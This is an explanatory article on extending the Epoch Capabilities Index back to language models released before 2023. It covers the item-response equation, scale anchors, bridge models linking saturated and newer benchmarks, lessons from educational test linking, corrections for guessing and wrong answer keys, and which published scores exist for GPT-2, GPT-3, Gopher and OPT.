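# Extending AI capability time series to models from before 2023

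## What does it mean to extend a capability time series backwards?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. MMLU, for example, consists of multiple-choice questions from 57 school, university and professional subjects, and a model's score is the share of questions it answers correctly. A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them, and researchers then turn to a harder one. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, benchmarks usually take one to three years to saturate.

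To follow progress for longer than that, researchers combine many benchmarks on one scale and plot each model's estimated position against its release date, which produces a capability time series. The best-known one comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch launched in late 2025, and it began with models released in 2023. Extending it backwards would mean adding early models, defined here as language models released before 2023, such as OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020), Meta's OPT (2022), and Google's PaLM (2022).

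### The exchange at the launch

A reader commenting on Epoch AI's launch post, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, objected that the index starts in 2023. The reader assumed that Epoch had left out older models because nobody could have tested them on the benchmarks that matter now, and wrote that this was understandable but still seemed like a mistake. Today's benchmarks will also saturate, the reader argued, and an index that starts in 2023 doesn't show that the method will still work when they do. The reader suggested adding earlier benchmarks that are now saturated and using them to extend the series back.

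One of the people behind the post replied that the premise was wrong and that Epoch AI saw no technical obstacle to including older models. The index already contained old benchmarks such as MMLU, GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic word problems), HellaSwag (choosing the sensible continuation of a passage) and WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to). But Epoch had few scores for models from before 2023 and feared that noisy estimates would mislead readers. It was trying to collect more data.

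The reply settles the point about the remedy, half of which Epoch had already carried out, but it does less to address the underlying worry. The index has already moved from easier benchmarks to harder ones since 2023, which is some evidence that the method works. But the reader was asking for a longer test, in which the method has to extend a trend across benchmarks that fell out of use before the index existed. That test requires early models.

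### The equation behind the index

The ECI borrows from item response theory (IRT), the statistics of educational testing. IRT estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together, so that students who sat different exams can still share a scale. In the ECI, AI models take the place of the students and whole benchmarks take the place of the questions. The relation that Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out is this:

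expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Each model has a capability, which Epoch publishes as the model's ECI, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. The sigmoid function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve. If a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the difference is zero and σ(0) is one half, so the model should score 50%. More capable models should score higher and less capable ones lower. The slope determines how quickly the score rises with capability around that midpoint.

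The scores used in the fit sometimes differ from the percentages developers report. On a test with four answer options, blind guessing gets about 25% right, so Epoch rescales the results so that guessing scores zero. A model that gets 40% right on such a test enters the fit with a score of (40 − 25) / 75, or 20%. This rescaling matters a good deal for early models because many of the old benchmarks are multiple-choice.

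The fitting procedure estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores at once. It does not use release dates, developers or computing power, so if estimated capability rises over the years, that is a finding rather than something the equation forces.

However, the method relies on the strong assumption that a single number can represent what a model is capable of. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), who introduced the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, say outright that this assumption is false. They adopt it for simplicity, since methods for combining benchmarks were largely untested, and defend it on the grounds that the resulting rankings look sensible. That defence rests mostly on models that people use and know well, and it would need fresh support for models that few people have used in years.

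### Why no single benchmark reaches from GPT-3 to the present

The table below shows the problem by applying the equation to two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. Epoch gives a slope of 0.08 for WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and 0.21 for ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. The rows for capabilities of 140 and 150 are Epoch's own, and the others come from the equation. The values 90 and 110 are stand-ins for weak models. GPT-5's score is 150 by definition, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's listing of Alexander Barry's work.

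| Capability (ECI) | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1% | under 0.01% |
| 110 | 6% | 0.06% |
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 166 | 84% | 99% |

ARC-AGI separates GPT-5 from GPT-6 Astra very well, but it can't distinguish the two weak models. They are 20 points apart, as far from each other as Claude 3.5 Sonnet is from GPT-5, yet both would score zero in practice. Ho and colleagues make the same point with GPT-2 and the original GPT. GPT-2 was much better, but both would get 0% on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems.

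A model needs about 13 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 on WeirdML. Epoch AI finds that the frontier (the models with the highest estimated capability when they came out) has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. At that pace, the frontier crosses this useful range in eleven months on ARC-AGI and two and a half years on WeirdML. This fits Epoch's figure of one to three years for a benchmark to saturate, but GPT-3 came out more than six years ago.

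A benchmark with a very shallow slope, such as WinoGrande, takes longer to saturate but is worse at distinguishing models of similar capability. In the fit of Ho and colleagues, which uses a different unit from the ECI, WinoGrande has difficulty 0 and slope 1, and OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 have capabilities of 2.28 and 2.51. That gap is about five months of progress at the frontier, but the equation gives expected scores of 91% for o1 and 92% for o3. A change in the wording of the prompt could easily shift a score by more than that difference.

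So a long series has to combine more than one benchmark, and two benchmarks can be linked only through models that have informative scores on both.

### What fixes the scale

The scores alone do not determine the numbers on the scale. Suppose a model has a capability of 150, and ARC-AGI has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. The equation multiplies the difference, 4.6, by the slope to get 0.966, which gives an expected score of 72%. Adding 1,000 to every capability and difficulty leaves the difference, and so the expected score, unchanged. Dividing every capability and difficulty by ten and multiplying every slope by ten also leaves the score unchanged, because 2.1 times 0.46 is again 0.966. Since shifting or stretching the whole scale this way does not change the fit, no amount of extra data would help to choose between the versions.

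Researchers therefore have to set the scale's zero and unit by convention, using models or benchmarks called anchors. Ho and colleagues used WinoGrande, setting its difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. For the ECI, Epoch uses two models, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch explains in its *FAQ* that the scale is arbitrary, that it chose the two values to put scores in a convenient range, and that the scale could change later. An ECI of 130 means nothing on its own, and only differences between models and changes in the speed at which the frontier rises are meaningful.

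Converting the paper's units to ECI points gives some idea of where early models might fall. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 1.81 in the paper's units, and GPT-5 is at 2.65. If that 0.84-unit gap corresponds to 20 ECI points, one unit is worth about 24 points. This puts GPT-4, at 1.60 in the paper, near 125 on the ECI, and the difficulty of WinoGrande near 87. The conversion is only approximate because the paper used GPT-5 at its "high" setting, Epoch named the "medium" setting when it launched the ECI, and the data have changed since. Still, it suggests that many early models would score well below 125, far outside the interval between the anchors.

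Because of that distance, new data on recent models can shift an old model's ECI by several points. A model's ECI is 130 plus 20 times the ratio of its gap from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5's gap from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If new data on recent models widened the second gap by a tenth, a model at 90 would move to about 94 without any new data on that model. Epoch's current method accounts for this. The two anchors have no uncertainty by construction, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them, so those intervals include uncertainty about the gap between the anchors.

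Adding early models to the series could therefore also change the estimates for later ones. Epoch AI fits all models and benchmarks jointly, and warns that a model's value may shift even if its own scores have not changed. Early models would provide new evidence about the difficulty and slope of the old benchmarks, which could slightly shift the later models' estimates. Only the values for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 would be certain to stay the same.

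### The cut-off at 2023 and its present status

In *Included benchmarks*, as it stood in September 2026, Epoch AI wrote that it excluded models released before 2023 from its index because of sparse data and that it hoped to increase coverage. The index then covered 59 benchmarks and reported scores for 264 models. It did include benchmarks from before 2023. Of the fourteen benchmarks for which Epoch relies on scores reported by developers, all but Cybench, a test of hacking skill, date from that period.

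Epoch AI has since changed the method, as Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry announced on 4 November 2026 in *Updating the Epoch Capabilities Index methodology to use a Bayesian model*. Ho and colleagues used a least-squares fit, which finds the single set of values that comes closest to the observed scores. The new Bayesian fit produces a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope. Epoch AI now reports the mean of that range for each model, with an interval that should contain the true value with 90% probability if the statistical model is right. The equation and the anchors are unchanged.

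It is uncertain whether Epoch kept the cut-off after the change. In its description of the Bayesian method, Epoch requires a model to have a minimum number of scores away from the extremes but gives no condition on release date. In September it listed both conditions together, so the omission could mean that Epoch has dropped the cut-off. But Epoch writes that it includes a model "only if" it meets the condition on scores, which leaves room for other filters, and it does not say that it has added early models. It would be wrong to cite the exclusion as current policy without a date, or to say that Epoch has lifted it.

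Whether the date rule still applies matters less than it may seem. Even if it has been dropped, an early model still has to pass the rule on scores, and the change in statistics has not fixed the shortage of data that Epoch originally gave as its reason for the date rule.

### Three questions that the exchange ran together

The reader and Epoch were partly talking past each other, because "can the index go back further?" can mean several things.

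One question is whether the structure of the data makes a link possible at all. A link requires models from between GPT-3 and the present whose scores are informative on both an old benchmark and a newer one, and the two benchmarks must measure something similar enough for the comparison to hold. Epoch's remark that nothing technical prevents a link answers this question. The equation supports that remark algebraically, but it does not establish whether HellaSwag tested the same ability in 2020 as it does today.

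Asking whether a series can be extended backwards can also mean asking whether there is enough data. Two early models with a dozen informative scores each can be placed more precisely than two with four scores near the floor, even if both pairs connect to the rest of the index. Epoch's stated reason for the cut-off concerns this need for enough data. Even for o1-mini, which Epoch has tested far more thoroughly than the early models, Epoch's September 2026 estimate of 136.6 had a 90% interval from 133.0 to 138.0. That five-point range equals about four months of progress at the frontier's recent pace. The interval for an early model with few scores is likely to be wider.

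Finally, data quality alone does not determine whether including early models improves the conclusions that people draw from the index. If an early model's interval is 20 points wide, its rank is very uncertain, but several such models might still show whether progress was much slower before 2023 than after. However, readers who see a smooth line running back to 2019 may trust it more than the underlying scores justify. Epoch AI was weighing this kind of risk when it worried about misleading readers, but it was using the old method then. It names better-justified intervals as a benefit of the Bayesian model. Such intervals weaken the case for leaving early models out, provided that people who use the chart look at them.

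## Can a saturated benchmark still link early models to current ones?

A saturated benchmark can still link early models to current ones if other models have informative scores on both it and a newer benchmark. A benchmark is saturated only for models that are too good for it. GSM8K, for example, no longer separates the leading models, but it separates weaker ones very well. Meta released its first LLaMA models in four sizes in February 2023, and an earlier edition of Epoch AI's ECI lists their GSM8K scores as 11%, 21%, 44% and 54%, from smallest to largest. GPT-4 came out a month later and scored 92%.

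The LLaMA models are slightly too recent to count as early models, but GPT-3 seems to be in a similar position on WinoGrande. When Ho and colleagues included models from before 2023 in one of their fits, a version of GPT-3 came out at 1.01 on their capability scale. WinoGrande has difficulty 0 and slope 1 on that scale, so the expected scores are 73% for GPT-3 and 93% for GPT-5, which is at 2.61. These scores are predictions from the fit, not measurements. WinoGrande is more useful for GPT-3 than for GPT-5 because a gain of 0.1 in capability raises the expected score by about two percentage points at GPT-3's level and by only 0.6 at GPT-5's.

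We can compare GPT-3 and GPT-5 without a test that suits both, as long as models in between connect an old test to a new one.

### How a bridge model joins two tests

A bridge model has informative scores on both a legacy benchmark (a now-saturated one that early models took) and a newer, harder one. In an invented example, both tests have a slope of 0.1 per capability point. An early model scores 30% on the legacy test, and a current model scores 70% on the new one. These two models have no test in common, but a bridge model took both tests, scoring 85% on the legacy test and 15% on the new one.

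Solving the ECI's equation for capability turns a score p into a distance between the model and the test:

capability − difficulty = ln(p / (1 − p)) / slope

| Score | Where the model stands |
|---|---|
| Early model, 30% on the legacy test | 8.5 points below the legacy test's difficulty |
| Bridge model, 85% on the legacy test | 17.3 points above the legacy test's difficulty |
| Bridge model, 15% on the new test | 17.3 points below the new test's difficulty |
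| Current model, 70% on the new test | 8.5 points above the new test's difficulty |

The early model is 8.5 + 17.3 = 25.8 points below the bridge model, and the current model is 25.8 points above it, so the early and current models are 51.6 points apart. We can calculate from the bridge model's two scores that the new test is 34.7 points harder than the legacy test, so we don't need to know in advance how hard either test is.

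The whole result depends on the bridge, however. Suppose the bridge's legacy score had been 88% instead of 85%, which a different prompt could easily cause. The bridge would then be 19.9 points above the legacy test's difficulty, and the gap between the early and the current model would grow by 2.6 points, to 54.2. Every other early model that took only the legacy test would move by the same 2.6 points, so a second early model with 50% on that test would stay 8.5 points ahead of the first. Since both ECI anchors are recent models, an error like this would move the whole group of early models up or down while the frontier stayed where it was.

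### What educational testing has learned about linking

Examination boards faced this problem long before AI researchers did. If two tests share no questions, a board can ask some people to sit both (common-person linking). If two groups sit different tests, the board can include some of the same questions in each (common-item linking). A bridge model is like the common person. The legacy test in the example works like a common item, because both the early model and the bridge took it.

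Winsteps' *Equating and linking tests*, part of the manual for a program that analyses test results, gives a procedure for common-person linking. Analysts first fit each test separately, then plot the shared test-takers' abilities on one test against their abilities on the other. They check that the points lie near a straight line with a slope close to 1. Someone whose point is far from the line behaved differently on the two tests, and analysts may leave that person out of the link. The manual recommends at least five shared test-takers, spread across the range of ability, and this check is impossible with only one.

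Linking tests through shared test-takers can work well. *Common person equating with the Rasch model* (1985) describes fourteen forms of a reading comprehension test that had no questions in common. Linking them through people's abilities gave practically the same result as a procedure based on question difficulty. The paper also points out that common-person linking helps researchers test whether the forms measure a single ability.

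But those fourteen forms were all versions of one reading test. In *Test Equating by Common Items and Common Subjects*, Yu and Osborn Popp (2005) use "equating" only for tests that measure the same thing and were designed to be equivalent. They use "calibration" for tests that measure the same thing but differ in design or difficulty, and "moderation" for tests that measure different things. Linking GSM8K to a harder set of mathematics problems looks like calibration, while linking HellaSwag to FrontierMath is much closer to moderation. Common-person linking, as they describe it, assumes that both tests measure the same thing.

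The closest parallel to a capability time series is vertical scaling, which puts the tests for successive school grades on one scale so that schools can measure pupils' growth. Each grade's test is harder than the last, and neighbouring grades usually share some questions. In *Vertical Scaling and Growth Using mirt*, Briggs simulates 1,000 pupils in each of grades 3 to 6, with ten shared questions between neighbouring grades. The estimated steps from each grade to the next were 0.82, 0.57 and 0.40, which total 1.78, and the true distance from grade 3 to grade 6 was 1.8.

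That simulation satisfies the statistical model's assumptions by design, but real school tests give much less consistent results. *A Meta-Analysis of Growth Trends from Vertically Scaled Assessments* (Dadey and Briggs, 2012) compared the vertical scales of 16 American states. Average growth in mathematics from grade 5 to grade 6 was 0.39 standard deviations, but ranged from 0.06 in one state to 0.84 in another. The scale features that Dadey and Briggs could identify explained little of this variation. Some of it may reflect real differences in growth, because the states have different pupils and schools.

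Other studies keep the pupils the same and vary how the scale is built. *The Impact of Vertical Scaling Decisions on Growth Interpretations* built eight scales from the same Colorado reading results by varying the statistical model, the linking method and the method of estimating ability. These choices stretched or compressed the scale, which changed how growth appeared, although growth slowed in the higher grades on all eight. *Growth across Grades and Common Item Grade Alignment in Vertical Scaling* (Student, Briggs and Davis, 2025) changed only which shared questions linked the grades. Growth in mathematics between grades looked much larger with questions from the upper grade than with questions from the lower grade. The upper-grade questions also seemed more prone to comparability problems.

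If the links stretch the early part of the series, AI progress before 2023 will look faster than it was, which would bias comparisons with progress after 2023. More data of the same kind would not necessarily fix this, because the distortion comes from the choice of link. It would be worth refitting the series with different legacy benchmarks to check whether the conclusion holds, as the slowdown did in Colorado.

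Error also grows with the length of the chain. If each of four links has an independent error of 3 points, the error over the whole chain is about 6 points, because some errors cancel. If all four links are off by 3 points in the same direction, the total error is 12 points. According to Winsteps, long chains also need stricter rules for when the program may stop refining its estimates, and questions far too easy or too hard for the people taking them can skew a link.

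### How precisely one score places a model

A score near 100% or 0% makes a poor link because the S-curve is flat there. The slope of the curve at any point is the benchmark's slope times p × (1 − p), where p is the expected score. That product is the change in score for each extra point of capability. To convert an error in the score into an error in capability, one divides by it:

error in capability = error in score / (slope × p × (1 − p))

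With a slope of 0.1, an error of one percentage point in the score changes the estimated capability by 0.4 points at a score of 50%, 0.8 at 85% and 5.1 at 98%. The formula is an approximation for small errors, and near the ceiling even one percentage point is too large, because going from 98% to 99% raises the estimated capability by 7.0 points while going from 98% to 97% lowers it by 4.2.

In an informal calculation with Epoch AI's public code, a model that scored 50% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest tier, would have an estimated ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75. A model that scored 95% would be at 176 ± 4. The uncertainty is about five times as large at 95%, as the formula predicts if the scatter in the scores stays the same.

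How steep a benchmark's slope is depends on its questions. If they are all about equally hard, models go from failing most of them to passing most of them within a narrow band of capability, which makes the slope steep. A test with a mixture of easy and hard questions has a shallower slope. With the slopes that Epoch AI gives for WeirdML (0.08) and ARC-AGI (0.21), a one-point error in the score has these costs:

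| Distance between model and difficulty | Error on WeirdML | Error on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 10 points | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 20 points | 0.9 | 3.3 |
| 30 points | 1.6 | 26 |

ARC-AGI works better for models within about 11 points of its difficulty, and WeirdML works better for models further away. A bridge model often has to be some distance from the difficulty of both tests, so benchmarks with shallow slopes make better links because they tolerate that distance. They also have to be reasonably consistent. The table assumes the same one-point error on both tests, and a noisy benchmark could lose its advantage.

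In practice the scatter varies along the curve. Epoch's current method assumes that it shrinks as the expected score p approaches 0% or 100%, in proportion to the square root of p × (1 − p). A benchmark with a scatter of 5 percentage points at 50% would have a scatter of 1.4 percentage points at 98%. With a slope of 0.1, the error in capability would rise from 2.0 points at 50% to 7.1 at 98%. If the scatter had stayed at 5 percentage points, the error at 98% would have been more than 25. High scores are therefore more informative under Epoch's assumption than the simple calculation suggests, but the error at 98% is still about three and a half times the error at 50%.

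New benchmarks have the same problem at the bottom of the curve. Ho and colleagues think their fit somewhat overestimated the difficulty of the hardest benchmarks, because few models had scored well on them and most of the data came from the flat part of the curve. Overestimating the difficulty of the newer test in a link would exaggerate the distance between early and current models.

### Guessing and wrong answer keys

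The equation assumes that scores run from 0% for a very weak model to 100% for a very strong one. Many legacy benchmarks don't behave like that. A more general version of the equation is:

expected score = floor + (ceiling − floor) × σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Random guessing scores about 25% on a test with four answer options. Epoch rescales scores to remove this floor before the fit, which drastically lowers the scores of weak models. If the legacy test in the invented example had four options and its scores were raw, rescaling would lower the early model's 30% to 6.7% and the bridge's 85% to 80%. With the slope still at 0.1, the gap between the early and the current model would rise from 51.6 points to 66.1.

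Rescaling corrects the bias but can't restore the lost precision. If the early model's 30% were taken at face value, an error of one percentage point in that score would shift its capability estimate by 0.5 points. After rescaling, the same error shifts the estimate by 2.1 points. Scores even closer to chance are mostly luck. A model that guesses on 1,000 four-option questions will typically score within about 1.4 percentage points of 25%. At 26.4%, its rescaled score would be 1.9%, which on its own would place the model about 40 capability points below the test's difficulty. At 23.6%, the rescaled score would be negative. Epoch replaces any score below 0.1% with 0.1%, which corresponds to 69 points below the test's difficulty.

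Epoch corrects for guessing by subtracting a fixed rate. Yu and Osborn Popp mention a version of item response theory that instead estimates the effect of chance from the data. They also recommend linking questions that are hard to guess, such as those with several correct options to select. GSM8K requires the model to produce a number, so by that standard it should make a better link than HellaSwag or WinoGrande for any model that can solve some of its problems.

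At the other end of the range, mistakes in the answer key stop even a perfect model from reaching 100%. Ho and colleagues note that some benchmarks have high error rates, which limit the maximum score. Suppose that 5% of the keys in the invented legacy test are wrong, making the ceiling 95%. The bridge model's 85% is then 89% of the maximum possible score, which puts it 21.4 points above the test's difficulty instead of 17.3. The early model moves up slightly, and the gap between the early and current models becomes 55 points. The correction would be much larger for a bridge model that scored 94%, moving it from 27.5 to 45.4 points above the difficulty.

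Epoch's published equation has no such ceiling. Adding one would require a good estimate of each legacy benchmark's error rate, and for scores near the ceiling, a mistake of one percentage point in that estimate would move the bridge by many capability points. Bridges with scores well below the ceiling are safer.

### How far the result depends on the S-curve

No one has shown that AI scores must follow this particular S-curve. Ho and colleagues also tried a clipped linear function, a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it fit the scores about equally well. The clipped line explained 86.8% of the variation and the S-curve 86.4%, but two other statistical criteria favoured the S-curve.

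Such a comparison can't establish how far apart an early and a current model are, because two curves can fit the scores equally well and give different distances. In the invented example, the S-curve with slope 0.1 rises by 2.5 percentage points per capability point at its midpoint. A straight line with the same steepness would put the early model 8 points below the legacy test's difficulty, close to the S-curve's 8.5, but it would put the bridge 14 points from each test's difficulty instead of 17.3. The total gap would be 44 points rather than 51.6, mostly because of the bridge's shorter distances.

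| Score | Distance from difficulty, S-curve | Distance from difficulty, clipped line |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 8.5 | 8 |
| 85% | 17.3 | 14 |
| 98% | 38.9 | 19.2 |

In a real fit, the line would have its own slope, and the ECI's anchors would cancel any stretching that affected the whole scale equally. The choice of curve would still matter if one part of the series relied on more extreme scores than another. For example, if links before 2023 used bridges at 95% and later ones used bridges at 70%, the S-curve would make early progress look faster relative to recent progress than the straight line would. Refitting the extended series with both curves would be an easy way to check for this effect.

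### Do real bridge models meet the conditions?

A sound link needs several bridge models that score in the middle of the range on both tests. A long series needs such a link at every step, because one missing or very weak link cuts off the earlier models from the later ones. Epoch AI's earlier edition allows a partial check on three mathematics benchmarks of increasing difficulty: GSM8K, OTIS Mock AIME (practice problems for an American high-school competition) and the easier tiers of FrontierMath.

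OTIS seems to link well to FrontierMath. OpenAI's o4-mini, at its high setting, scored 82% on OTIS and 17% on FrontierMath, close to the hypothetical bridge's 85% and 15%. GPT-5 mini, at its medium setting, scored 78% and 19%, and several other models had similar pairs of scores.

The step from GSM8K to OTIS is much weaker. Only five models in the data have scores on both:

| Model | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME |
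|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 82% | 3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (May 2024) | 82% | 4% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 90% | 1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 91% | 7% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 92% | 1% |

There are five of these models, the number that Winsteps recommends, but they are bunched together near the ceiling of GSM8K and the floor of OTIS. Their scores on the two tests also don't fall along a line, since the two versions of GPT-4 are among the best on GSM8K and the worst on OTIS. If OTIS had a slope of 0.2, linking through the March version of GPT-4 alone would put its difficulty about 10 points higher than linking through GPT-4o mini alone, mostly because GPT-4 scored 1% on OTIS and GPT-4o mini scored 7%.

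Epoch's rule for including a model only partly protects against this. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% after rescaling, but a model that qualifies keeps all its other scores, and the four can all come from benchmarks of similar difficulty. Educational practice is sometimes stricter. Winsteps' *Person-free and Item-free measurement* describes splitting a test into an easy half and a hard half, dropping anyone with a zero or perfect score on either half, and checking whether both halves give the remaining people the same ability estimates.

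The ECI's joint fit can link GSM8K to OTIS through benchmarks of intermediate difficulty, so it does not depend on a direct link between them. Ho and colleagues used MATH Level 5, which consists of competition problems, and GPQA Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions. They note that Epoch's internal evaluations, which include both benchmarks, generally cover many of the same models.

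An intermediate test can greatly reduce the error in linking two tests that are far apart. Suppose two tests with slopes of 0.1 are 70 points apart and each score has an independent error of one percentage point. A bridge halfway between them would score 97% on the easier test and 3% on the harder one, and the estimated distance between the tests would have an error of 5.0 points. Adding a third test in the middle, with a bridge on each side of it, would reduce the error to 1.6 points, even though the chain is longer. If the tests are only 35 points apart, as in the invented example, a third test would reduce the error only from 1.1 points to 1.0. The third test might also measure a somewhat different skill, so it might not be worth adding.

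The weak step between GSM8K and OTIS concerns models from 2023 and 2024, which the index already covers. The LLaMA models are on the early side of that step and still have ECI values, from 96 to 112 in that edition. An early model with informative scores on the same legacy benchmarks would be linked to current models through the LLaMA models, so it would not need a new link of its own. Its ECI value would be subject to any error already in theirs.

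## Which scores exist for models from before 2023, and which can still be collected?

The data behind a capability index form a grid of models by benchmarks, and most of the cells are empty. In their main analysis, Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks for 179 models, all released in 2023 or later. These scores fill 19.5% of the 6,802 cells, or about seven per model. The older data would add only about 100 scores, from what they describe as a handful of models.

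The fit works even when most scores are missing, as long as enough models share benchmarks. For an early model, nearly all of the shared benchmarks have to be old ones.

### The old benchmarks in the index

Epoch AI runs some of the ECI's benchmarks itself and takes results for others from public leaderboards. The table lists the fourteen benchmarks, thirteen legacy ones and Cybench, for which Epoch relies on developers' scores. The release dates come from Ho and colleagues.

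| Benchmark | Released | Task |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | June 2016 | Predicting the last word of a passage |
| TriviaQA | May 2017 | General-knowledge questions |
| ARC (unrelated to ARC-AGI) | March 2018 | School science questions |
| OpenBookQA | September 2018 | Science questions that require common sense |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | Eight language-understanding tasks |
| HellaSwag | May 2019 | Choosing the sensible continuation of a passage |
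| WinoGrande | July 2019 | Working out what a pronoun refers to |
| Adversarial NLI | October 2019 | Judging whether one statement follows from another |
| PIQA | November 2019 | Common sense about the physical world |
| MMLU | September 2020 | Exam questions in 57 subjects |
| GSM8K | October 2021 | Grade-school arithmetic word problems |
| ScienceQA | September 2022 | School science questions |
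| BIG-Bench Hard | October 2022 | Varied tasks that earlier models found difficult |
| Cybench | August 2024 | Hacking |

Some scores are missing because the benchmark came out after the model. Only the first four benchmarks existed when OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, and nine existed when it presented GPT-3 in May 2020. ScienceQA and BIG-Bench Hard came out late in 2022, after most of the early models.

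The index contains two other benchmarks from before 2023, ARC-AGI and MATH Level 5, and Epoch runs MATH Level 5 itself. But ARC-AGI is far too hard for early models, and MATH Level 5 probably is too.

### Why the early record is thin

Developers released fewer language models before 2023, but *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) catalogued the tests that researchers had used on more than 40 of them. So the shortage in Epoch's data partly reflects what Epoch chose to collect. According to Ho and colleagues, Epoch gives priority to widely used benchmarks that are not yet saturated and that cover economically valuable tasks. They also concentrated on highly cited models. These priorities are sensible for tracking current AI, but they give little reason to look up a minor 2021 model's score on HellaSwag.

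The existing scores also come from different tests, because each developer chose its own. DeepMind tested its Gopher model (2021) on 152 tasks but could compare it with earlier language models on only 124. Liang and colleagues found that the papers introducing Google's T5 and an early Anthropic model had no datasets in common. For several other models, they found no public results.

Even scores on the same test weren't always comparable. Some researchers fine-tuned a model on HellaSwag, training it further on examples of the task, while others only put instructions or examples in the prompt. T5's score came from fine-tuning and GPT-3's from prompting. An index that mixed the two kinds of score would partly measure the extra training.

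### What developers published for four early models

A model's score can depend on how many solved examples its prompt contains. A zero-shot prompt has no examples, a one-shot prompt has one, and a few-shot prompt has several. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), gives results for all three. DeepMind's paper on Gopher, *Scaling Language Models* (2021), compares MMLU scores for three early models. In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) tested Meta's OPT-175B with GPT-3's prompts to compare the two models.

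| Model | Legacy benchmark | Published score | Examples in the prompt | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | MMLU | 32.4% | Not stated | *Scaling Language Models* |
| GPT-3 | LAMBADA | 76.2%, 72.5%, 86.4% | 0, 1, several | *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* |
| GPT-3 | HellaSwag | 78.9%, 78.1%, 79.3% | 0, 1, several | *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* |
| GPT-3 | TriviaQA | 64.3%, 68.0%, 71.2% | 0, 1, several | *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* |
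| GPT-3 | WinoGrande | 70.2%, 73.2%, 77.7% | 0, 1, several | *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* |
| GPT-3 | PIQA | 80.5%, 80.5%, 82.8% | 0, 1, several | *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* |
| GPT-3 | ARC (Challenge set) | 51.4%, 53.2%, 51.5% | 0, 1, several | *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* |
| GPT-3 | OpenBookQA | 57.6%, 58.8%, 65.4% | 0, 1, several | *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* |
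| GPT-3 | SuperGLUE | 71.8% | 32 | *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* |
| GPT-3 | MMLU | 43.9% | 5 | *Scaling Language Models* |
| Gopher | MMLU | 60.0% | 5 | *Scaling Language Models* |
| Gopher | HellaSwag, WinoGrande, PIQA | 0.2%, 1.2% and 4.1% behind Megatron-Turing NLG, a larger model | Not stated | *Scaling Language Models* |
| OPT-175B | HellaSwag, WinoGrande, PIQA, ARC, OpenBookQA, SuperGLUE tasks | Charts comparing it with GPT-3 | 0, 1, several | Zhang and colleagues |

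OpenAI tested GPT-3 on all nine legacy benchmarks that existed at the time, including Adversarial NLI, and its MMLU score brings the total to ten. Leaving out SuperGLUE and Adversarial NLI, GPT-3's best scores after correcting for guessing are 86% on LAMBADA, 72% on HellaSwag, 71% on TriviaQA, 66% on PIQA, 55% on WinoGrande, 54% on OpenBookQA, 38% on ARC and 25% on MMLU. These eight scores all fall between 10% and 90%, and Epoch's rule requires only four in that range.

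The case for including GPT-2 is much weaker. Its MMLU score of 32.4% becomes 9.9% after the correction, just below the 10% threshold. The lack of data is therefore a good reason to leave out some early models, but not GPT-3.

Early models also have scores on tests outside the index. On RACE-h, a set of reading questions from high-school examinations, GPT-3 scored 46.8%, Megatron-Turing NLG 47.9% and Gopher 71.6%. Such a test could help place early models relative to each other, even if no current model ever took it. But it would need results from at least three models, because the fit would use up two scores in estimating the test's difficulty and slope.

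### Developer-reported scores and their settings

GPT-3's few-shot setup varied between tests. OpenAI's researchers could usually fit between 10 and 100 examples into the prompt. Where a separate set of practice questions was available, they tried a few different numbers of examples on it and used the best one for the final test. On LAMBADA, they also changed the format to filling in a blank, which made it clear that the answer had to be a single word.

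These choices can greatly change a model's estimated capability. GPT-3's WinoGrande score rises from 70.2% with no examples to 77.7% with several. After the correction for guessing, the rise is from 40% to 55%. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, that would raise the estimated capability by 6 points, or about five months of progress at the frontier's recent pace. On HellaSwag, adding examples would raise the estimate by only 0.3 points, so no standard correction could convert zero-shot scores into few-shot ones.

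Copying another developer's prompts doesn't fully solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-3's prompts and tried to recreate OpenAI's setup, and OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3 on ten tasks. But when they ran GPT-3 through OpenAI's interface on MultiRC, a SuperGLUE task, they could not reproduce its published result. They concluded that their methods probably differed from OpenAI's. Both families of models also gave erratic results on three other SuperGLUE tasks, which Zhang and colleagues attributed to small test sets of 56, 104 and 277 questions. With 56 questions, one more correct answer raises the score by almost two percentage points.

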